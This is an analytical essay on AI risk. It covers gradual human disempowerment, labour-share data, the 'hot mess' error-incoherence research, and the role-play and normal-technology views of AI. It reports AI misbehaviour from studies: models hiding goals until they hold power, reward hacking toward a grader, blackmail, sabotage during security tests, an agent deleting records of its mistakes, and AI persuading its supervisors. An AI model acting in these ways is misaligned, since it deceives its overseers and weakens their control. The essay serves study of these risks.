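People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit control, which nobody has to exercise. For example, a state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whether or not they ask. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

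| | What it needs from people | What AI could supply instead | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers and customers | Labour, and decisions about what to buy and where to invest | Wages, and the threat of a strike or boycott |
| State | Taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxable profits, automated offices and policing | The power to withhold money, refuse orders or revolt |
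| Culture | Minds that invent, spread and adopt ideas | Writing, companionship and an audience | A limit on ideas that ruin the people who hold them |

People's explicit controls over economies, states and cultures weaken as these systems depend less on people. A strike, for example, puts no pressure on an employer whose factory can run without the workers.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that this framework assumes today's institutions are aligned well enough for people to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't think institutions satisfy people completely, and their argument needs only the weaker claim that people have some protection because institutions depend on them. That protection can be very poor, as the famine under Mao showed, but a government that relies on farmers can't starve them indefinitely, whereas one with automated farms could.

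Competition would push organizations to replace people with AI, as in the story of the production web. Kulveit and colleagues add two less obvious pressures. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes for human workers, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI. Expecting automation can also bring it closer. If a hospital expects software to read its X-rays in five years, it may stop training radiologists now, and then need the software because it has too few radiologists.

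### Ideas that no longer need healthy hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas, customs and beliefs that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to carry them, which limits how much damage an idea can do. For example, the Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members.

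AI systems that write, recommend and respond to content could keep an idea circulating even if it harms everyone who believes it. People eventually learned to distrust spam, but AI systems could try out new variants of an idea faster than people can learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless early example of how a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines can easily reproduce it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data for later models, and unrelated models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

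### From lost jobs to lost influence

The argument depends on how failures in different institutions connect. Suppose that a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profit, and that the government taxes all income at 30 percent. AI then doubles the country's income, but wages fall to 20. The government responds generously and makes up the workers' loss in full:

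| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Wages after tax | 42 | 14 |
| Government payments to workers | 0 | 28 |
| Workers' total income | 42 | 42 |

Nobody is poorer, and the government has slightly more left for other spending than before. But the workers have lost most of their leverage. A general strike used to cost the government at least 60 percent of its revenue, and more once idle factories stopped making profits. Now the direct loss is 10 percent. The government also supplies two thirds of the workers' income and can threaten to withhold it. Because 90 percent of its revenue comes from taxes on profits, the owners' threat to move abroad is much stronger. If a later government halves the payments to please the owners, workers can vote against it but have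 little else to bargain with.

The intelligence curse describes the state's part of this chain. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one institution in the obvious way puts more strain on another, which they call shifting the burden. Redistribution repairs the economy but makes people depend on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them. If people then ask the state to protect them from AI-made propaganda, they give the state more control over what they read.

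Kulveit (2025) argues in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that critics tend to miss this connection. When he describes how people could lose their economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When he describes how the state could stop listening to people, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable separately, but both rely on institutions that need people less and less.

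The chance that the economy, the state and culture all fail people depends on how closely the failures are linked. If each has a 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent if the failures are independent and 30 percent if a single common cause decides all three. Kulveit gives good reasons to think that the failures are linked, but nobody has measured how strongly.

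### Acting before the leverage is gone

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts much of this chain and proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. It argues that legislators should pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries that hold back may fall behind. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

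Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed criticism of the paper, includes a more promising idea. The state could give everyone a one-time grant funded by AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In the example, workers who owned 22 percent of the country's capital would receive 28 a year after tax, so they would need no payments from the government.

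Kulveit answered that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. One of his co-authors added that a person who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone whose labour has no value may starve. Both points are fair, though seizing everyone's shares is more drastic than reducing an annual payment. Ownership this broad would also be a big change. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the bottom half of American households held about 2 percent of the country's wealth and the top tenth held nearly three quarters.

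### If AI systems do what they are told

Davidson's main objection is that people who own and direct well-aligned AI would stay in control. Human wages may disappear, but if AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Their spending would determine which cultural products are profitable. The heads of governments and AI companies would command systems that obey them. Most people could lose nearly all their influence this way, but the result would be an extreme concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

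He accepts that everyone could lose control even if AI were aligned, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might look after their interests better than they do.

Kulveit replies that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. An AI that runs a government department will probably serve the department, and the person nominally in charge may just sign what it produces. He compares this to Britain's tax office, which collects money in the king's name although the king has practically no say in the spending. If government AI obeyed the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to resist.

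The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that royal power wasn't lost unnoticed: Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. David Duvenaud, another co-author, gave a better example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to others. This is good evidence that owning today's assets doesn't guarantee a share of future wealth. But in both cases power passed to other people, so neither example shows how humanity as a whole could lose it.

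Davidson therefore has the better argument about AI that faithfully serves whoever directs it. But the distinction may make little difference to most people, since they would have lost their influence either way. He agrees that the route is new, because the elite wouldn't need to stage a coup and could let markets and competition take their course.

The case for universal disempowerment is stronger if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson constructed such a scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, people can keep up with their rivals only by using AI systems that give them a little of what they want and spend more than 99 percent of the resources on the systems' own aims. People gradually adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, such as the idea that an AI's goal of making paperclips is as good as anyone's goal. Davidson doubts that such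 partial alignment would last for years, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. Fixing it would depend on the flawed systems being good enough to do the research and on somebody being willing to pay for it.

### Why people might notice and still not act

Owners and voters could presumably get excellent advice, including warnings, from the same AI that replaced them. Davidson thinks a few dozen people might lead the dominant countries and companies, and that they could easily coordinate once they learned from truthful AI where they were heading. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

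But warnings may not reach people. Customers often prefer flattery, so companies may not sell an AI that tells customers unwelcome things. Political leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available.

People may also understand a warning and make the trade anyway. One example from David Krueger and his co-authors' side of the debate is a person who accepts wealth and power for a hundred years and lets an AI do as it pleases afterward. People who take such deals get ahead, which puts pressure on everyone else to do the same. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better business strategy. Rivals who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains. They may also need to inspect each other's AI before they can trust it, which a foreign government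 is unlikely to allow.

This trap, like the one in Alexander's fish-farm example, is easiest to escape when a few people make all the decisions. That is a weakness in Davidson's answer, because nearly everyone would already have lost control to those few people, even if they might keep humanity as a whole from losing it.

Voting offers a way out of this dilemma. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers companies run by AI, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the example above, workers could vote themselves a share of the country's capital, and they would have the best chance of getting it while the government still depended on their taxes. Davidson argues that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it much better once it starts. He is right that they will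 understand it better, but they may have less leverage by then.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If households lost their incomes before the government provided a replacement, many companies would lose their customers, and the resulting slump could cut off funding for new AI.

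80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, is very uncertain about how likely any of these scenarios are. It lists several reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help solve the problem, the harm might stop well short of an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, and a world run by AI might not be bad. It still considers the problem potentially very important and wants more people to study it. That seems reasonable, since the argument's steps are mostly plausible but come with no estimates of their strength.

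### What the process would look like from inside

The earliest signs of gradual disempowerment would probably be economic. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content comes from AI and how close people's relationships with AI systems become. Their political indicators include how complex legislation is and how effectively democratic procedures still influence results.

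Wages are an unreliable warning sign. In a simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People could also grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

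A loss of influence also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost their influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. More automation doesn't prove that either condition has been met.

### The falling share of income that goes to workers

The economic sign has appeared in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A separate official series covers businesses outside farming and goes back to 1947. The figures here come from Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a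 new low*, and Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*:

| Period | Labour's share of business income |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the time since 2010 | 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Most of the fall in labour's share of the American economy since 2000 had happened by about 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused that part. The decline does seem to have sped up recently. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November speech that it had been particularly steep over the past year, EconoTimes reports. The fall also weakens the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share has been remarkably stable at about 60 percent for over a century.

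Barr gave three explanations that research supports: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Part of the fall in labour's share comes from accounting, because the share drops when the owner of a small firm takes her earnings as profit instead of salary, even if nobody's work has changed. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much each factor contributes. Gregory Daco, an economist cited in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI.

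The AI boom could lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers, if the companies that sell chips and computing make unusually large profits. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If income per worker had grown by 40 percent while labour's share fell from 63.9 to 52.8 percent, average pay would still have risen by about 16 percent.

Evidence that fits several explanations shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that gradual disempowerment has begun. If a record-low labour share is 90 percent likely if it has begun and 70 percent likely if it hasn't, seeing one should raise their estimate only to about 24 percent.

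### Young workers and other early signs

Comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't is a better test. Many researchers have done this for people starting their careers, with mixed results. At Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

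A weak labour market could explain some of this. Barr (2026) noted in a February speech that American job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year. When companies barely expand, people looking for their first job suffer most, with or without AI. A weak market doesn't explain why jobs exposed to AI did worse than others, though those industries may have had other problems, such as hiring too many people during the pandemic.

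Evidence for the later links in the chain is harder to find. Governments in developed countries still get far more revenue from taxing people's work and spending than from corporate taxes. If that changed sharply while governments became less responsive to voters, it would be much stronger evidence than a low labour share, because neither accounting nor weak unions would easily explain both changes.

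*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides a different kind of published indicator. It looks for conversations in which an AI assistant may lead a user to form a distorted picture of reality, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Following an AI's advice doesn't count by itself. These patterns became more common over time in conversations that users had rated, but it is uncertain whether the assistants, the users or the kinds of conversation people rate had changed. The study also concerns individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are worried about institutions. Someone could think clearly with an AI's help and still lose their job, their bargaining power and their influence over the government.

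## Harm from AI systems that pursue no consistent goal

A paperclip maximizer, a company seeking profit and a government seeking revenue all try to increase something. An AI system might instead do harm the way a distracted driver does, through actions that serve no goal and differ from one day to the next. That would make every archetype discussed so far less plausible, because an agent that can't stick to a plan can't seize power to carry one out, and a fully automated company or ministry needs AI workers that complete their tasks.

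### The hot mess hypothesis

The usual argument for catastrophe assumes that a superintelligent AI would also be *supercoherent*, meaning that its behaviour would fit a single goal far better than any person's or institution's does. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, doubted this. He argued that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are a "hot mess" who keep changing their goals and undermining their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

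He tested the idea with 14 acquaintances who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence (one person had two roles). Nobody ranked it by both, and he didn't tell them the hypothesis. Entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence among living creatures, AI models and organizations. This is easy to believe of organizations, since the people in a large company often want different things.

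Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined two different things: how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone who wants a career, three children and a prize-winning garden has no single goal, but may pursue all three without much self-sabotage. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that clever animals may only look incoherent. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people might understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

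Even if the hypothesis is true, a smarter agent isn't necessarily safer. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.8 has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 30. Jakub, in *Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"*, therefore thinks it more useful to ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment. A LessWrong commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* restates the argument as the claim that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one, and calls that claim obviously wrong. The dodo is a good counterexample. The sailors and settlers who came to Mauritius from 1598 had many different aims and weren't trying to exterminate the dodo, but they and their animals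 wiped it out within about a century.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. (Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, is one of the authors.) They split a model's error into two parts, which a pair of faulty bathroom scales can illustrate. One scale always reads 3 kilograms too high. The other reads 3 too high half the time and 3 too low the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both. In the first scale all of it is *bias* squared, a steady lean in one direction, and in the second all of it is *variance*, or inconsistency. In general,

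error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. A result of 0 means that a model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its errors have no consistent bias. They measure variance and error by giving one trained model each question at least 30 times and comparing the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they mostly use a version of the formula designed for probabilities, which also splits error into bias and variance.

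A capable system with a wrong goal should make errors that show bias, because it would keep steering toward the same bad outcome, while a system with no consistent goal, called a "hot mess", should make errors that show variance.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The experiments, from the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered questions about graduate-level science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed bugs in real software. One safety question, about being disconnected, produced some of the highest variance in the data, with Sonnet 4 switching between the two possible answers almost every time.

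The clearest result is that, on every kind of task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues then split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

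Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a different and much smaller effect than the model happening to think for longer than usual. The larger budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because extra reasoning lets a model catch its own mistakes.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both. The results therefore don't support a general law that smarter models make less consistent errors, and the paper's later summary fairly describes the relationship as inconsistent.

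Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably. This is mildly encouraging, but every training example came from an optimizer with the right target, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. The bias of the smaller models therefore reflects a lack of skill.

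### A better system with a worse score

Error-incoherence is easy to misread, as two invented systems show. The last two rows give the result of averaging ten independent answers from each system, which divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias alone:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| System B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
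| A, average of ten answers | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| B, average of ten answers | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.29 |

B is less biased than A and also varies less. Its total error is an eighth of A's, yet its incoherence score is more than three times as high because bias makes up a smaller share of its error. The score therefore doesn't measure how erratic a system is overall, but it is useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging removes 72 percent of B's error but less than a quarter of A's. Averaging works for answers to questions, but not for an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

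*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection using the example of a system whose variance is small but whose bias is even smaller. Such a system has a very high incoherence score, and the critic asks why that score should reassure anyone that the system won't pursue hostile goals. At the other extreme, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence". The newer name is better because the measure describes only errors.

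The problem is easiest to see when each attempt either succeeds or fails. If a model fails with probability p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is its success rate. If we treat Anthropic's reruns of its worst security incident as repeats of a single test, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 for Claude Mythos 5 to 0.7 for the two newer models, because the newer models did severe harm less often.

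The main result isn't an artefact of this arithmetic, though. The software tasks use pass-or-fail tests, and error-incoherence would have fallen if longer tasks had simply made every test harder. It rose, so a larger share of the failures on longer tasks must have come from tests that the models sometimes passed.

Difficulty could still explain the result in another way. Suppose a model has a firm misconception about an easy four-option question and picks the same wrong option every time. Its error-incoherence is 0. On a harder question, it has no idea and picks at random, so its error-incoherence is 0.5 with the squared-error version of the measure. The score rises because the model moved from a misconception to guessing, which has nothing to do with whether it pursues a goal.

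The comparison of short and long attempts was meant to address this, and it does rule out some explanations. But a long argument may be able to make several answers to a question plausible, while a short one can do so for only one or two. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers regardless of which model or person was reasoning. An experiment that lengthened the reasoning without changing the available arguments would be more convincing, though it's hard to see how to run one.

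### What these tests would miss

The same critic complains that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". Suppose system B has a hidden goal and acts on it only when nobody could stop it. On a science test it would have no reason to do anything except answer as well as it can, so its row in the table would stay the same.

Defenders of the measure can correctly reply that such a system would have a very large bias, because it would bring about the same unwanted outcome whenever it got the chance. But the bias appears only in a test that gives the system that chance, which a multiple-choice exam does not.

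Hägele and colleagues also left out a more ordinary kind of bias by using tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to account for most of the error as models improve. A model that has learned to please a mistaken grader, as some reward-seeking models might, would have this kind of bias. They conclude that reward hacking and badly chosen objectives deserve relatively more attention, and that a perfect optimizer of a goal nobody trained for is less of a concern.

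The study is good evidence about the ordinary mistakes of models from 2025. It is also some evidence against the squiggle maximizer, since a skilled planner with a firm wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence about later systems. AI companies want agents that can complete long jobs, and the erratic behavior that keeps an agent from pursuing a wrong goal for a week also keeps it from running a week-long project. Companies that make agents reliable enough for such projects will also remove much of the protection against agents that pursue a wrong goal.

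### Models as players of characters

A system with no lasting goal can still act purposefully for the length of a conversation. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including the words of saints, swindlers and fictional robots. Later training makes it usually play one character, the helpful assistant. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what the model wants, and it is more useful to ask which character it is playing.

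Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out this view in "Role play with large language models" (*Nature*, 2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start. A model may not have settled on one, so if the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it can name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers.

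Harm then depends on the character that a prompt or training brings out. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both sets of examples, but only the first set implied that whoever wrote it had bad intentions. The blackmailing models that Kutasov and colleagues studied are a similar case, since they seem to have imitated AIs from science fiction.

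Error-incoherence has another weakness under this picture. Suppose a prompt makes a model act as a saboteur in 10 percent of runs, and the sabotage always succeeds. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9 and the sabotage looks like noise. Yet 10,000 runs would include about a thousand determined, competent acts of sabotage. A model can behave inconsistently between runs and still pursue a goal consistently within one, and a single run may last long enough to do serious damage.

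The idea that models play roles fits some of the evidence from 2026 better than the rest. Training models on good advice and on stories about admirable AIs improved their behaviour in situations the training didn't cover, which supports the idea. The security incidents also fit fairly well, if we think of the models as contestants in a hacking exercise who stayed in the role for too long. But Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when investigators strengthened the hints that its targets were real, and a role that depends only on the prompt should have changed more easily. The late o3 checkpoint is harder to explain this way. It sided with its grader across many tasks, and reinforcement learning had apparently given it a tendency that didn't depend on the story it was in.

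This picture is also only partly reassuring, because developers are trying to make AI systems present the same character in every conversation. A system whose character always has the same aims effectively has a stable goal, and whether that is dangerous depends on the character.

### AI as normal technology

Another rival view focuses on the people who build and use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to spread through the economy over decades, because organizations change slowly and nobody hands important decisions to a system they can't rely on. They expect people and institutions to stay in control in the meantime.

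Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story with the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and somebody will shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to pass many such small tests before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They accept that AI systems may learn to deceive their testers, but regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI will help solve.

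They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero. Similarly, when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was already either going to hit or not, and further observations settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of research now would reveal whether a war will happen.

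The harms they do expect are accidents, misuse and slower damage to society, such as inequality and the decline of the free press. A tool that Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis pursued no goal, but it missed two thirds of cases. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available when a hospital needs the prediction. Ordinary institutions can often deal with such failures. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the more careful ones have done better, partly because regulators can take away a licence. Institutions have dealt less well with social media because it is much harder to prove that a news feed harmed someone.

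Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model, such as from email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, doesn't have the information to distinguish marketing from fraud.

### The picture after 2026

Events in 2026 have supported parts of this account. According to TechCentral, Google announced in May that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. The article also describes bank staff working through scores of weaknesses that AI had helped to find. Criminals attacking and institutions patching is what one would expect from a normal technology.

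Slow adoption of AI, the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that makes the future look manageable, doesn't slow down criminals. They concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change. They expect real danger for hospitals, schools and power grids, and want governments to spend much more on defending them. They also admit that the US government isn't known for its competence at this sort of work.

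The security incidents are harder to fit into this account. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on tests to stop bad systems before anyone gives them real power, but in 2026 models did the damage during the tests. This can be called an industrial accident, since people had misconfigured the connections, but it was harmful only because the systems could work toward an objective through many steps in an unfamiliar network, which a hot mess couldn't have done. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026) suggests that the laboratories and government testers took days to notice, and asks whether an ordinary customer, such as a bank, would notice at all.

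Institutions can learn only from accidents they hear about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several cases, including a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and warns that limits in the European reporting rules could leave similar incidents unreported.

Some of the essay's predictions about capabilities also look doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that both predictions are failing. The one about persuasion matters more, because an AI that could persuade its supervisors would weaken the human control that their account depends on. If that prediction fails, their view of accidents and misuse could still hold, but their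 confidence about catastrophic misalignment would be much less justified.

### Telling these pictures apart from goal pursuit

The pictures predict different harms, and different things should make each harm more or less common:

| Picture | Harm to expect | What should change how often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent goal | Accidents that differ from run to run | Shorter tasks, repeated attempts, independent checks |
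| A player of characters | Threats, lies or sabotage that suit a story | Names and setting in the prompt, stories in the training data |
| A normal technology | Negligence and crime | Who uses the system, and what the harm costs them |
| Pursuit of a wrong goal | Similar outcomes by different routes | Whether the harm serves the goal, and whether anyone could stop it |

A single incident can belong in several rows. For example, a careless laboratory may give a model a role, and the model may play it so fully that it pursues the role's goal.

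Experiments can separate the causes better than incidents can. If an agent deletes the record of its own mistakes in 20 of 100 runs, engineers can block the command it used and run the test again. If the deletions were random slips, they should nearly stop. If the agent was trying to get rid of the record, it will look for another command, and the rate may stay close to 20 in 100. Next, the engineers can rename the agent and rewrite its thriller-like prompt as a dull office memo. A large drop in deletions would suggest that the agent was playing a character. Finally, they can change the test so that the agent gains nothing by deleting the record. If the deletions stop only then, they were probably a means to an end.

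Researchers have already run tests of this kind, and in two of them the models' behaviour seemed goal-directed rather than an incoherent "hot mess". The agents that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful, so they were pursuing a goal, even if it was only the task in the prompt. In the o3 experiments, researchers varied what a model believed about its grader, and its behaviour changed accordingly.

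An agent that hides a goal until it has real power would pass all of these tests, because each offers only a small or fake opportunity to act on that goal. Testing the agent with real power would be too dangerous. To detect such a goal, researchers need to examine a model's internal workings or how its tendencies develop during training, but neither method can yet reliably show that a model has no such goal.
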